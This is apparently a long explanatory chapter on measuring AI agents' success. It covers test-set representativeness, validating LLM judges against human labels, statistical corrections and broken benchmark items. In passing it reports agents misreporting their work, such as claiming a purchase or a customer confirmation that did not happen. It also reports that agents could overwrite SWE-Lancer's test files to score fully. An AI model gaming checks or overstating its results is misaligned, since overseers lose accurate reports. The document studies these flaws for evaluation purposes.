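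Other papers use different criteria to decide which work should count. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) chooses tasks to cover the skills shared by 287 computer-related occupations. This needs far fewer tasks than sampling each occupation, but it assumes that an agent that can analyse data for one job can do so for another. *JobBench* (2026) builds its tasks from surveys of what workers want to hand over to an AI. A tedious chore could rank high by that measure but low by wages.

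A benchmark that doesn't match the labour market may still be good, since a company choosing a programming agent has no use for legal tasks. The mismatch matters when people use a score as evidence about work in general, or about their own work. The Conversation's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026) points out that mathematics makes up 41% of that exam, so a customer service team can learn almost nothing from the scores about which model to use. The article recommends that users devise their own tests.

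### Starting from failures

Anthropic recommends that teams writing their own tests start with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. Early in development, a change to the agent often has a large effect, so a small set is enough to detect it. Later changes have smaller effects, so the team needs more tasks and harder ones.

This is good advice for finding and fixing faults, but such a set can't estimate how often the agent succeeds. The team chose the items because the agent had failed them, so the agent's first score will be low even if it handles nearly everything else. The set also can't show that a change has broken something the agent used to do well, because it contains only cases the agent had failed.

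It can even show an improvement when the agent hasn't changed, because agents behave differently from run to run. Suppose that out of 1,000 requests, the travel company's agent always handles 700 correctly, always fails 100, and gets each of the other 200 right 70% of the time. It will succeed on about 840, the same 84% as before, and fail 160, including 60 from the unreliable group. If the team reruns the same agent on those 160 failures, it will pass about 42, raising the score from 0% to 26%. To measure real progress, the team has to rerun the old version alongside the new one.

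Anthropic says that turning user-reported failures into test cases ensures that the set reflects actual usage. This seems too strong, and Anthropic warns in the same article that user feedback is sparse, self-selected and skewed towards severe problems. Customers will complain about a missing refund, but few will report being refunded too much.

Anthropic also recommends including cases where the agent should not do something. If all the items are refunds that the agent wrongly refused, an agent that refunds everybody will get full marks. For web search, Anthropic's own team needed both questions that called for a search and questions that the model should answer from memory. A balanced set prevents one-sided tuning, but it doesn't match the mix of real traffic either, so it too needs weights to give an overall success rate.

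The travel company can look for failures and still estimate its success rate if it starts from a random sample. It could draw 2,000 recent requests, of which perhaps 100 led to a complaint. Staff would label all 100 of those and a random 100 of the other 1,900, and each item in the second group would count 19 times as much as an item in the first. The company can calculate these weights because it knows each request's chance of being selected, which nobody knows for a collection of bug reports.

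Rudd and colleagues suggest comparing the scores with customer satisfaction, and treat high scores alongside unhappy customers as a sign that the set is unrepresentative. This mismatch is a useful warning, but it could also mean that the grader is too lax or that customers dislike a policy the agent applied correctly.

### Selecting items by difficulty

Some benchmarks keep only items that models get wrong. Humanity's Last Exam rejected any question that a leading model could answer, and the University of Sydney (2026) says this is why the exam's first scores were so low compared with other tests.

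Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, used a similar filter for questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. They kept a new question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. They then wrote close variants of each question and kept only those that a panel of seven models sometimes failed. Finally, they removed questions that fewer than three of four people could solve and those with unclear wording or wrong answers. This left 544 prompts in 136 families of four.

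An invented example shows how much such a filter can change a score. Suppose a team has 1,000 candidate questions, 900 easy and 100 hard. Models fail each easy question once in 1,000 tries on average and each hard one once in five, so the average failure rate is about 2%. The team gives each question to five models four times, 20 tries in all, and keeps it if any try fails. If failures are independent, about 18 easy questions and 99 hard ones will survive. The average failure rate on the surviving questions is about 17%, although the models haven't changed.

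Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that their exam isn't a uniform sample of everyday queries. The five best models got 96% to 98% of its prompts right on a single try, and they presumably fail even less often on ordinary easy questions. Visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, but that share can't be assumed to hold in everyday use, because 58% of the exam's prompts include an image.

Filtering can also be unfair to the models used for it, because a question may enter the set through a single chance error by one of them. Kelly and colleagues scored 18 models, none of which was on their filtering panel, so the most direct form of this problem does not arise. But all 18 come from the same three companies as the panel models, and related models may share weaknesses.

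Selecting by difficulty still makes sense for finding weaknesses or telling strong models apart. On a representative set of easy questions, the best models would all score close to 100%, and a team would need a very large number of items to see a difference. On Humanity's First Exam, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were 6.6 points apart on single tries, and 29.4 points apart when a model had to answer all four prompts in a family correctly on four tries each. That is good evidence about which model is more consistent on questions of this kind, but it doesn't show how often users will see either one fail. Weighting the questions can't show this either, because Kelly and colleagues wrote the questions themselves and nobody knows how often users ask anything similar.

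### What Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires

For some systems, representativeness is a legal requirement. Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires training, validation and testing data to be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete". The European Commission's 2021 draft would have required the data to be entirely free of errors. No golden set described so far could have met that standard. The final text sets no numerical threshold for either representativeness or errors.

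The Act defines what the data should represent by the system's intended purpose, which is closest to the intended range of use. It requires the data to have suitable statistical properties with regard to the people on whom the provider intends the system to be used, and to reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting as far as that purpose requires. A set that matched current traffic could therefore fall short if the provider also intended the system for a group of people who hardly use it yet.

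Article 10 covers only high-risk systems. These include AI for recruitment, credit scoring, education, critical infrastructure, law enforcement and border control, as well as safety components in products such as medical devices. A travel company's refund agent would not normally count as high-risk, but an agent that ranks job applicants would. The Act defines testing data as data used to evaluate a system independently before it goes on the market, so a golden set that a provider uses for that purpose falls under the article.

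The requirement was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In 2026, the European Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone it until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

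## Checking automated graders against human labels

Labelling agents' attempts is slow. The labellers for *Counsel* spent about 20 minutes on each customer service conversation, even though they only checked errors that a model had already flagged. At that pace, labelling 1,000 attempts would take about 333 hours, and a team would have to repeat the work after every major change to its agent. Teams therefore usually have people label a small set of attempts, use those labels to measure how often an LLM judge is wrong, and let the judge grade the rest.

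The shop already uses a script to check refunds in the database. The shop wants a judge for things the database doesn't record, such as whether the agent described the refund policy correctly. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the judge gives each attempt a single pass or fail.

### From criteria to a measured judge

1. The team writes the criteria for a pass.
2. Staff label 200 recorded attempts without seeing the judge's verdicts.
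3. The team splits the attempts into a tuning half and a measuring half. Attempts at the same case go into the same half because they resemble each other.
4. The team runs the judge on the tuning half, reads the cases where it disagrees with the labels, and rewrites its prompt until it does well.
5. The team runs the finished judge on the measuring half and counts its errors.

The split is necessary because a prompt can fit the quirks of the attempts it was tuned on. If the team changes the prompt after seeing the results of step 5, the measuring half has become tuning data and the team needs fresh labels. Some disagreements in step 4 will be labelling mistakes. The team should correct them, but it should also recheck some labels the judge agreed with, because otherwise the corrections can only bring the labels closer to the judge's verdicts.

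People rarely finish the criteria before they start labelling. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners use EvalGen, a tool in which a language model suggests criteria and writes checks for them. The user marks outputs good or bad, and the tool keeps the checks that best match those marks. The practitioners needed criteria to grade outputs, but they changed those criteria as they graded, and some revised earlier grades. Shankar and colleagues call this "criteria drift" and conclude that nobody can settle the criteria completely before judging real outputs.

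At the shop, a labeller might pass the first 30 attempts, including some where the agent asks for the order number twice, then decide that asking twice is a fault. Those labels would then follow a different rule from the rest. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) reports similar revisions, but raises the question of whether people are discovering what they want or merely reacting to the outputs in front of them. Both probably happen. A criterion inspired by one odd attempt may be useless for the next thousand, so the team should let the criteria change during a first batch, settle the wording, and relabel that batch from the start. It should label the measuring half only under the final wording.

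### Sensitivity, specificity and precision

Suppose the judge gives these verdicts on the measuring half.

| Human label | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Failure | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 77 | 23 | 100 |

Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of real successes that the judge passes, here 72 / 80 = 0.90. Specificity is the share of real failures that the judge fails, here 15 / 20 = 0.75. Precision is the share of the judge's passes that are real successes, here 72 / 77, or about 0.94.

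Precision depends on the agent as well as the judge. If a weaker agent succeeded on 600 of 1,000 attempts, the same judge would pass 540 of the successes and 100 of the 400 failures. Its precision would fall to 540 / 640, or 84%, even though its error rates on successes and failures had not changed.

A judge that approves nearly everything can still have high accuracy if most of what it grades is good. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), 14 language models checked feedback that models had written on 366 faulty programs. Most approved over 96% of the good feedback but typically rejected less than 25% of the bad. If nine-tenths of the feedback is good, a judge with those rates is about 89% accurate, slightly below the 90% it would get by approving everything.

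The judge in *PROBE* (2026), a study of whether agents follow policies, had the opposite fault. It flagged violations in 77% of 207 cases, while people found them in 20%. It caught 38 of the 42 real violations but also flagged 121 of the 165 cases without one. The human annotators had disagreed about only one case, so the question was clear. With violations counted as positives, the judge's sensitivity is 90% and its specificity 27%. If compliance were counted as positive, the two figures would swap, so a report has to state which it means.

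### Scripts and judges on web tasks

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) was the first large comparison of automated graders with human labels for web agents. It covers 1,302 trajectories from agents built on four models and run on five existing benchmarks. Six experts in web agents labelled whether each attempt succeeded, caused side effects or got stuck repeating the same actions. A second expert relabelled part of the set and agreed with the first about success in 89.3% of cases.

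The benchmarks' own scripted rules had a precision of 83.8% but a recall of only 55.9%, so they rejected nearly half of the successful attempts. One rule required the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and failed an agent that gave the same answer in a full sentence. The most precise of the 12 LLM judges, which used GPT-4o, had a recall of 83.1% and a precision of 69.8%, so about three in ten of the attempts it passed had failed.

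These opposite errors affected the reported success rates, as the results on the WebArena benchmark show.

| Agent's model | Experts | GPT-4o judge | Scripted rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The judge was too lenient and the rule-based grader too strict. Both ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, although the experts scored GPT-4o nine points higher. If a grader had overrated every agent by the same amount, its ranking would still have matched the experts'.

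The judges often accepted the agent's own account of events. In one task, the user asked the agent to buy a box of cereal. The agent only put it in the basket, but the judge wrote that the agent had purchased it. An agent that reports success confidently can therefore get a better score than it deserves.

The experts made mistakes too. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), another expert rechecked 30 attempts sampled from the highest-quality ones labelled successful and judged that eight had failed. This is one person's opinion of a small sample, but it suggests that some of the apparent false rejections by the rules and judges were correct.

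The rules' low recall is also stronger evidence against matching text than against scripts in general. *OpenComputer* (2026) uses scripts that read the exact state of an application after the agent has finished. The scripts agreed with human verdicts on 113 of 120 tasks, while an LLM judge agreed on 95. The shop should keep its database script for refunds and use a judge only where a script has no such state to read.

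### Phone tasks, and whether elaborate judges help

*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) also compares automated graders with human labels, for agents that operate Android phones. Two to four graduate students labelled each of 931 attempts across 59 apps. They agreed 88.4% of the time on average and discussed their disagreements. The team tested six judge designs, each on five models, and accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%.

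If two labellers are equally reliable and err independently, 88.4% agreement means each is right about 94% of the time. By that rough estimate, even the best judge was slightly less reliable than one graduate student.

The best judge was also the simplest, receiving only the task, the list of actions and 48 screenshots from the attempt. In 25 comparisons with more elaborate designs, it was significantly more accurate in 15 and significantly less accurate in none. With GPT-5-mini, it used about a sixth as much text and image data as the elaborate design that used the most.

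Judges with similar accuracy can make opposite errors. Wang and colleagues examined attempts that at least four of the five older designs got wrong. With GPT-5-mini, 30 of the 48 errors were false rejections, often because the judge looked at the last screenshot and missed an earlier success. With Qwen2.5-VL, 71 of the 78 errors were false acceptances, commonly of incomplete work or of attempts that broke a condition such as choosing the nearest car park.

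A team choosing a judge to compare agents should check both how often it accepts failed attempts and how often it rejects successful ones. Across the 30 combinations of design and model in the phone study, a judge's precision had no correlation with how well it reproduced the human ranking of agents. The correlation was 0.90 for F1, which combines precision and recall, and 0.87 for balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. A likely reason is that a strict judge can be very precise while rejecting many successful attempts, which may lower some agents' scores more than others'.

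Evaluators can adjust how strict grading is by changing how many judges must pass an attempt. With GPT-5-mini, requiring passes from at least three of the six judge designs gave 90.0% precision and 93.3% recall. Requiring five passes raised precision to 95.1% but lowered recall to 67.4%.

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, also favours simple judges. It compared five ways of instructing a judge, using work that experts had already scored, including school essays, long biology answers, responses to harmful requests, and 70 attempts by agents to order DNA through a supplier's software. The simplest method put the experts' scoring guide into a single prompt. The other four used a model to rewrite the guide, split it into weighted criteria, checked items one at a time, or used DSPy, a program that automatically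 searches for better prompts.

The study measured error as the average distance from the experts' score, as a share of the scale. On the DNA tasks, GPT-4.1's error was 3.8% with the plain guide and 18.8% with the prompt DSPy found. On the responses to harmful requests, its error rose from 9.8% with the plain guide to 46.9% with DSPy's prompt. Dev and colleagues suspect overfitting, because DSPy had tuned its prompts on silver data, which here means examples that one model wrote and another scored. The result is therefore a reason for caution about tuning on silver data, not about tuning in general.

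The plain guide was not always the best method. On the biology answers, which have up to 22 criteria each, Claude 3.5 Haiku's error fell from 26.3% to 15.5% when it checked the criteria one at a time. The models in the study are also old now. But a team can try the plain guide in an afternoon, and should use a more complicated judge only if it does better on the measuring half.

### When people see only what the judge flagged

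*Counsel* tests whether a judge can find an agent's mistakes and explain them. Two models, one run at both low and high reasoning effort, examined the agents' steps and wrote a criticism of each step they considered wrong. Three experienced data scientists marked each criticism as right, right about the location but badly reasoned, or unwarranted. All three labelled the first 15 trajectories, and their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was about 0.78.

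The labellers reviewed only the steps that a judge had flagged. This saved a lot of time, but the dataset measures precision much better than recall because nobody looked for errors that every judge had missed.

| Judge | Flags | Real error at that step | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 430 | 362 | 84% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 453 | 266 | 59% |
| Qwen3-235B | 248 | 216 | 87% |

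Qwen3 had the highest precision of the judges, but GPT-OSS with high effort found about two-thirds more real errors in the same attempts. Neither judge's recall can be calculated, because the total number of errors is unknown.

The labellers also read each criticism before deciding whether it was right, which may have made them more likely to accept it. The shop could avoid both problems by having staff label some complete attempts without seeing the judge's comments, including attempts in which the judge found nothing wrong.

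### Correcting the judge's pass rate

Once a team knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity, it can correct the pass rate the judge reports. Let p be the agent's true success rate and q the share of attempts the judge passes. The judge passes some real successes and, by mistake, some real failures:

q = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain p gives:

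q = p × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

Solving for p gives the correction:

p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applied it to LLM judges.

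Suppose the shop releases a new version of its agent, and the judge passes 640 of 1,000 new attempts. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.75:

p = (0.64 + 0.75 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.75 − 1) = 0.39 / 0.65 = 0.60

The estimated true success rate is 60%. As a check, 600 real successes would produce 540 passes and 400 real failures would produce 100 more, for a total of 640.

With this judge, the raw rate is too high when the true success rate is below about 71% and too low when it is above that. If the old version's true success rate was 80%, the judge would have passed 77% of its attempts. The raw rate would then fall by 13 points between versions when the true rate fell by 20, because the judge's errors shrink every difference to 0.65 of its true size.

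That factor, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. The correction divides by J, so the corrected estimate is unstable when the judge is weak. For the judge in *PROBE*, J is 0.17. If that judge flagged 80% of a new set of cases instead of 77%, the estimated share of violations would rise from 20% to 39%.

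### How certain the corrected figure is

The shop estimated specificity from just 20 failed attempts, and luck could easily have changed the result. Lee and colleagues therefore combine the uncertainty in the judge's pass rate with the uncertainty in its two error rates. Writing Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity, the variance of the corrected estimate is approximately:

[ q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + p² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ ] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

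Here n is the number of new attempts, m₀ the number of labelled failures and m₁ the number of labelled successes. For the shop, n is 1,000, m₀ is 20 and m₁ is 80, and the 95% interval runs from about 46% to 74%. If the shop had ignored the judge's errors, it would have reported 64% with an interval from 61% to 67%, which is narrower but excludes the best estimate.

About 70% of the variance comes from the 20 labelled failures. Labelling 50 failures and 50 successes instead would narrow the interval to between 48% and 72%. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot sample first to find out which kind of attempt needs more labels.

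It might be better for staff to label 100 of the new attempts and not use the judge at all, since the margin of error would be about 10 points, compared with 14 for the corrected judge. Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected judge beats the same number of human labels used directly, assuming that judge verdicts are free and unlimited. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85%. Even at 90%, the judge helps only when the agent's true success rate is between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on human preferences between chatbot answers was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini, a much smaller model, was good enough on an easier benchmark.

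Direct labelling has to start again with each new agent, but the shop can reuse its old labels as long as the judge's error rates stay the same.

### Prediction-powered inference

Another method uses human labels on the new attempts and the judge's verdicts together. As *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) explains, Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference in 2023 to combine many machine predictions with a small number of human labels. In its basic form:

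estimate = judge's pass rate on the unlabelled attempts + (human pass rate − judge's pass rate on the labelled attempts)

Suppose staff label a random 100 of the new attempts and pass 61, while the judge passes 66 of the same 100. The judge's pass rate is five points too high, so if it passes 64% of the other attempts, the estimated pass rate is 64 − 5 = 59%.

A refined version, PPI++, decides how much weight to give the judge:

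estimate = human pass rate + λ × (judge's pass rate on unlabelled attempts − judge's pass rate on labelled attempts)

The weight λ is near 0 for a useless judge, so the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels, and is closer to 1 for an accurate judge. With the shop's judge, 100 human labels and 1,000 unlabelled attempts, the margin of error is about 7 points, which is smaller than with either the human labels alone or the corrected judge.

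PPI++ should be at least as precise as the human labels alone when there are enough labels, but it can do worse when there are very few. The software that accompanies *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* does not report judge statistics on fewer than 15 labelled items.

The labelled attempts must resemble the unlabelled ones. If the shop used its old measuring half, in which people passed 80 attempts and the judge passed 77, the basic method would add three points to the judge's pass rate and estimate 67% when the true rate was 60%. The Rogan-Gladen correction avoids this error because it uses the judge's error rates, not the old agent's success rate. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) found the same difference in an experiment that varied the share of successes among the labelled items. The correction's average error stayed below 0.7 percentage points, while the study's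 own method, though otherwise more precise, was off by as much as 14 points.

### When the error rates change with the agent

The correction assumes that the judge is as good at recognising a new agent's successes and failures as it was with the old agent's. This can fail if the new agent makes different mistakes. Suppose the shop's old agent mostly failed by refunding the wrong amount, which the judge usually noticed. The new one more often claims that the customer confirmed a refund when they didn't, and the judge misses half of its failures. Specificity falls to 0.50, and the same 64% pass rate now implies:

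p = (0.64 + 0.50 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.50 − 1) = 0.14 / 0.40 = 0.35

The shop would report 60% when the true figure was 35%. The risk is greater if the team has trained the new agent to score well with this judge.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that an automated judge can reverse the ranking of two models. The study used exam questions with known answers, so each model's true accuracy was known. On biology, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw scores from Mistral Large as the judge put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates increased the error, putting Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval from 19 to 49.

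The judge was much worse at grading Gemma than Qwen, with a J of 0.09 compared with 0.38. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly found that Gemma was ahead, but it put the lead at 14.9 points, about three times too high.

Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and reporting the difference with an interval. A clear difference rules out assuming that the error rates are the same for both models, but failing to find one doesn't make that assumption safe. On mathematics, the interval included zero and the two models were almost exactly equal, yet the correction based on shared error rates still put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

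The shop therefore needs some new human labels for each major version of its agent. If it labels only attempts the judge passed, it can detect false acceptances but not false rejections, so it should also label some attempts the judge failed.

### Replacing a labeller with a model

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test of whether a model can take over a labeller's job entirely. The test requires at least three people to label the same 50 to 100 items. It then sets aside one labeller at a time and measures whether the model or that person agrees more with the others.

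Suppose Ana, Ben and the model pass an attempt and Carla fails it. When the test sets Carla aside, the model agrees with both remaining labellers and Carla agrees with neither, so the model wins. When it sets Ana aside, she and the model both agree with Ben and disagree with Carla. This tie counts as "at least as good" for both.

For each labeller, the test calculates how often the model was at least as good as the person (ρ_model) and how often the person was at least as good as the model (ρ_person). The model beats that labeller if the data show, with statistical significance, that:

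ρ_model > ρ_person − ε

The allowance ε reflects that human labellers cost more than the model. The model passes the whole test if it beats at least half of the labellers, after a correction for multiple comparisons.

Suppose that on 100 attempts the model does better than Ana on 8, Ana does better on 12 and they tie on 80. Then ρ_model is 0.88 and ρ_person is 0.92. With an ε of 0.10, the gap of 0.04 is within the allowance, but 100 attempts are too few to make the result significant. With an ε of 0.15, the model would beat Ana on the same data. A team should therefore choose ε before it sees the results.

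Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets, and on nine of them at least one model passed. This supports replacing a labeller only on those tasks. *AltRA-Test*, a later version that checks whether adding a model to the panel lowers agreement by more than a small margin, also recommends testing each task separately. It adds that when people hardly agree with one another, a model can pass even if nobody's labels contain useful information.

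Both tests compare the model with people, so neither can detect a mistake that the model and the people share. A model that accepted the same invented tool results as Gurram's labellers would score highly as a replacement for them, while a checker that recomputed the results would score lower because it disagreed with the labellers' mistakes.

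## What a benchmark score means when the reference set has errors

Suppose the shop's agent passes 160 of the 200 cases, a score of 80%. Even if every label and every verdict is correct, another 200 cases drawn from the same work would have given a somewhat different score. At 95% confidence, the earlier sample-size formula, solved for the margin of error, gives:

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) ≈ 0.055

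The score is therefore 80%, give or take 5.5 points, and halving that margin would take 800 cases. The margin covers chance differences in which cases the team sampled and how the agent behaved in that run. It doesn't cover wrong labels or broken tasks, which distort the score however many cases there are.

Comparing two agents on the same cases is more precise than comparing their scores on different cases. Suppose a rival agent passes 152 cases, or 76%. If the agents had taken different sets of 200 cases, the margin of error on the four-point gap would be about eight points. On the same cases, only those where one agent passed and the other failed affect the gap. If the first agent alone passed 18 cases and the rival alone passed 10, the margin of error falls to about five points. McNemar's test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as 18 to 10 if each of those 28 cases were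 equally likely to favour either agent. That probability is about 18%, so the shop doesn't yet have good evidence that the first agent is better.

### Repeated attempts

An agent can pass a case on one run and fail it on the next. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested 12 combinations of model, surrounding software and randomness setting, running each ten times on the 500 coding tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst runs of each combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Scores varied even at temperature 0, where a model should always choose its most probable next word. If a new agent beats an old one by two or three points on a single run, the difference may be due to chance.

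Repeating the runs helps, but it can't replace adding cases. Suppose the shop's agent always passes 140 of the cases, always fails 20 and passes the other 40 half the time. It still averages 80%. Running every case five times would narrow the margin only from 5.5 points to 4.8, and no number of runs would bring it below 4.6, because the rest of the uncertainty comes from which cases the shop has. Repeats are more useful for testing whether a change helped on these particular cases, because the margin on the agent's average then falls from 3.1 points with one run to 1.4 with five.

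A team that has repeated attempts can also report two other scores. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at an item succeeds. Pass^k, which Yao and colleagues introduced with τ-bench, is the probability that all k succeed. If an agent succeeded on c of n recorded attempts at an item, the estimates are:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The team averages the results over all items. For an item with seven successes in ten attempts, there are 120 possible sets of three attempts. One set contains only failures and 35 contain only successes, so pass@3 is 119/120, or about 0.99, and pass^3 is 35/120, or about 0.29.

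These scores can separate agents that have the same average.

| Agent | Average (pass@1) | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always passes 140 cases, never passes 20, passes 40 half the time | 80% | 89% | 71% |
| Passes every case 80% of the time | 80% | almost 100% | 33% |

The agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested fell between these extremes. Devstral-2, a large open coding model, had a pass@1 of 63.5%, a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%. DeepSWE-preview, a smaller one, had 34.4%, 52.9% and 15.5%.

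Pass^k should matter more to the shop, because many customers will bring similar requests and each expects a correct refund. Pass@k suits tasks where there is a way to pick out the good attempt, such as coding with thorough tests. Bjarnason and colleagues describe pass@k as an optimistic bound on what a model can do. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) makes the more careful point that pass@k neither predicts nor limits what the agent could achieve after further training.

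Pass@5 and pass^5 both magnify a grader's mistakes. If a grader wrongly passes 5% of failed attempts at random, an agent that never succeeds will have a pass@5 of about 23%, because one false acceptance in five attempts is enough. If the grader wrongly fails 5% of good attempts at random, a perfect agent will have a pass^5 of about 77%.

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) counts a task as solved only if the agent passes every repeated run, then uses McNemar's test to compare two settings on the same tasks. This is a sensible way to check whether a change made an agent more dependable, but it makes the count of solved tasks especially sensitive to false rejections.

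### Broken items

Suppose 30 of the 200 cases (15%) are broken, so no agent can pass them by doing the task properly. For example, the expected outcome in one case might follow an old refund policy that the agent never sees. Agent A solves 90% of the valid cases and agent B solves 80%.

| | Valid cases passed (of 170) | Broken cases passed (of 30) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 153 | 0 | 76.5% |
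| Agent B | 136 | 0 | 68% |
| Agent B with leaked answers | 136 | 20 | 78% |

If neither agent passes any broken case, the benchmark still ranks them correctly, but the gap shrinks from 10 points to 8.5. If B's training data included the stored answers and B reproduces them on two-thirds of the broken cases, B takes the lead. The error bars would not reveal this, because those 20 passes are counted like any others.

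An agent's score is:

score = (1 − b) × v + b × w

Here b is the share of broken items, v is the agent's pass rate on valid items, and w is its pass rate on broken ones. Broken items raise or lower every agent's score, but they change the ranking only when w differs enough between agents. In this example, B overtakes A once it passes more than 17 of the 30.

Broken items also make up a larger share of failures as agents improve. An agent that solves 98% of the valid cases fails about three of them, along with the 30 broken ones, so roughly nine in ten of its failures come from errors in the dataset. Ansari and colleagues found a similar proportion in their physics audit.

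Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, drew on such problems to write the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. Under the checklist, a benchmark has task validity if an agent can solve a task exactly when it has the ability being tested, and outcome validity if a passing result means the agent really succeeded. Of the ten popular benchmarks they assessed, seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in how they reported results.

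A set like the shop's could easily repeat one of these flaws. In 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, the customer asks for something the policy forbids, so the expected outcome is an unchanged database. An agent that does nothing passes all of these tasks and scores 38%, while an agent built on GPT-4o scores 35%. When no refund is due, the shop should therefore also check that the agent told the customer why, and it should publish the score of a do-nothing agent next to the scores of real agents.

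Other flaws in the ten benchmarks raised or lowered scores. In SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, an agent could overwrite the test files and score 100% without doing any of the work. In OSWorld, which tests agents on desktop tasks, website changes after the benchmark's release broke 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this lowered one agent's score on the Chrome tasks by 28 points. Applying the checklist would reveal both flaws, since it covers whether agents can reach the answers and whether the environment stays fixed after release.

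### Rereading every attempt

To estimate how often official verdicts are wrong, auditors reread agents' attempts and compare their own verdicts with the official ones. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had three experts do this for 496 tasks from four benchmarks of tool use, which took 89 hours. The experts disagreed with the official verdict on 92 tasks, or 18.5%.

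| Benchmark | How it grades | Tasks | Wrong verdicts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, shop tasks | Database comparison and checks on messages | 112 | 11 | 9.8% |
| MCP-Atlas | LLM judge compares claims | 89 | 12 | 13.5% |
| BFCL v4 | Comparison of tool calls and simulated state | 200 | 40 | 20.0% |
| LiveMCPBench | LLM judge with generated criteria | 95 | 29 | 30.5% |

On τ²-bench, eight of the 11 wrong verdicts were false rejections and three were false acceptances, so this agent's score was about 4.5 points too low. In one false rejection, a customer cancelled two bookings and asked what the remaining flights cost. The agent correctly answered $708, but the check required the figure 1628, which included flights the customer was cancelling. (The audit lists this flight task under the shop's tasks, presumably by mistake.) In one false acceptance, a customer wanted to return two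 orders, and the agent transferred the conversation to a human without returning anything. The agent still passed because the check required the database to stay unchanged.

Vaghasiya and colleagues ran only one model on each benchmark, so their audit can't show whether wrong verdicts change how models rank. A model that behaves differently might receive more or fewer wrong verdicts.

Scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8% across 23 runs of LiveMCPBench with the same model and settings. A range tends to widen with more runs, so the standard deviation of 5.4 points is a better figure to compare with other benchmarks. It is still very large. If the 95 tasks varied independently, the standard deviation should be at most about 4.7 points. The excess could be chance, or something such as a faulty tool may have affected many tasks in the same run.

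Part of the variation comes from the grader, which writes new criteria for every task each time it runs and then judges the attempt against them. But the agent also behaved differently from run to run, and these results don't show how much each contributed. Measuring the grader's share would require running it repeatedly on the same recorded attempts.

### Rereading only the failures

Reviewing only the failures takes less work, and it is how most teams find faults in their own sets. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 150 attempts that five web and desktop benchmarks had recorded as failures, and judged 23 of these verdicts wrong (15.3%, 95% interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In 16 cases the agent had succeeded and the grader had rejected it. In the other seven, the task itself was broken. One, for example, asked for the battery level of a virtual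 machine with no battery.

The rate of wrong verdicts differed across the five benchmarks, but the samples are too small to rank them. WorkArena, a set of office tasks, had no wrong verdicts among its 24 failures, which is compatible with a true rate as high as 14%. Human reviewers saw only 104 of the 150 attempts. The labels for the other 46 come from two language models that agreed, so a shared error would have gone unnoticed. The reviewers did check a sample of 30 cases where the models agreed.

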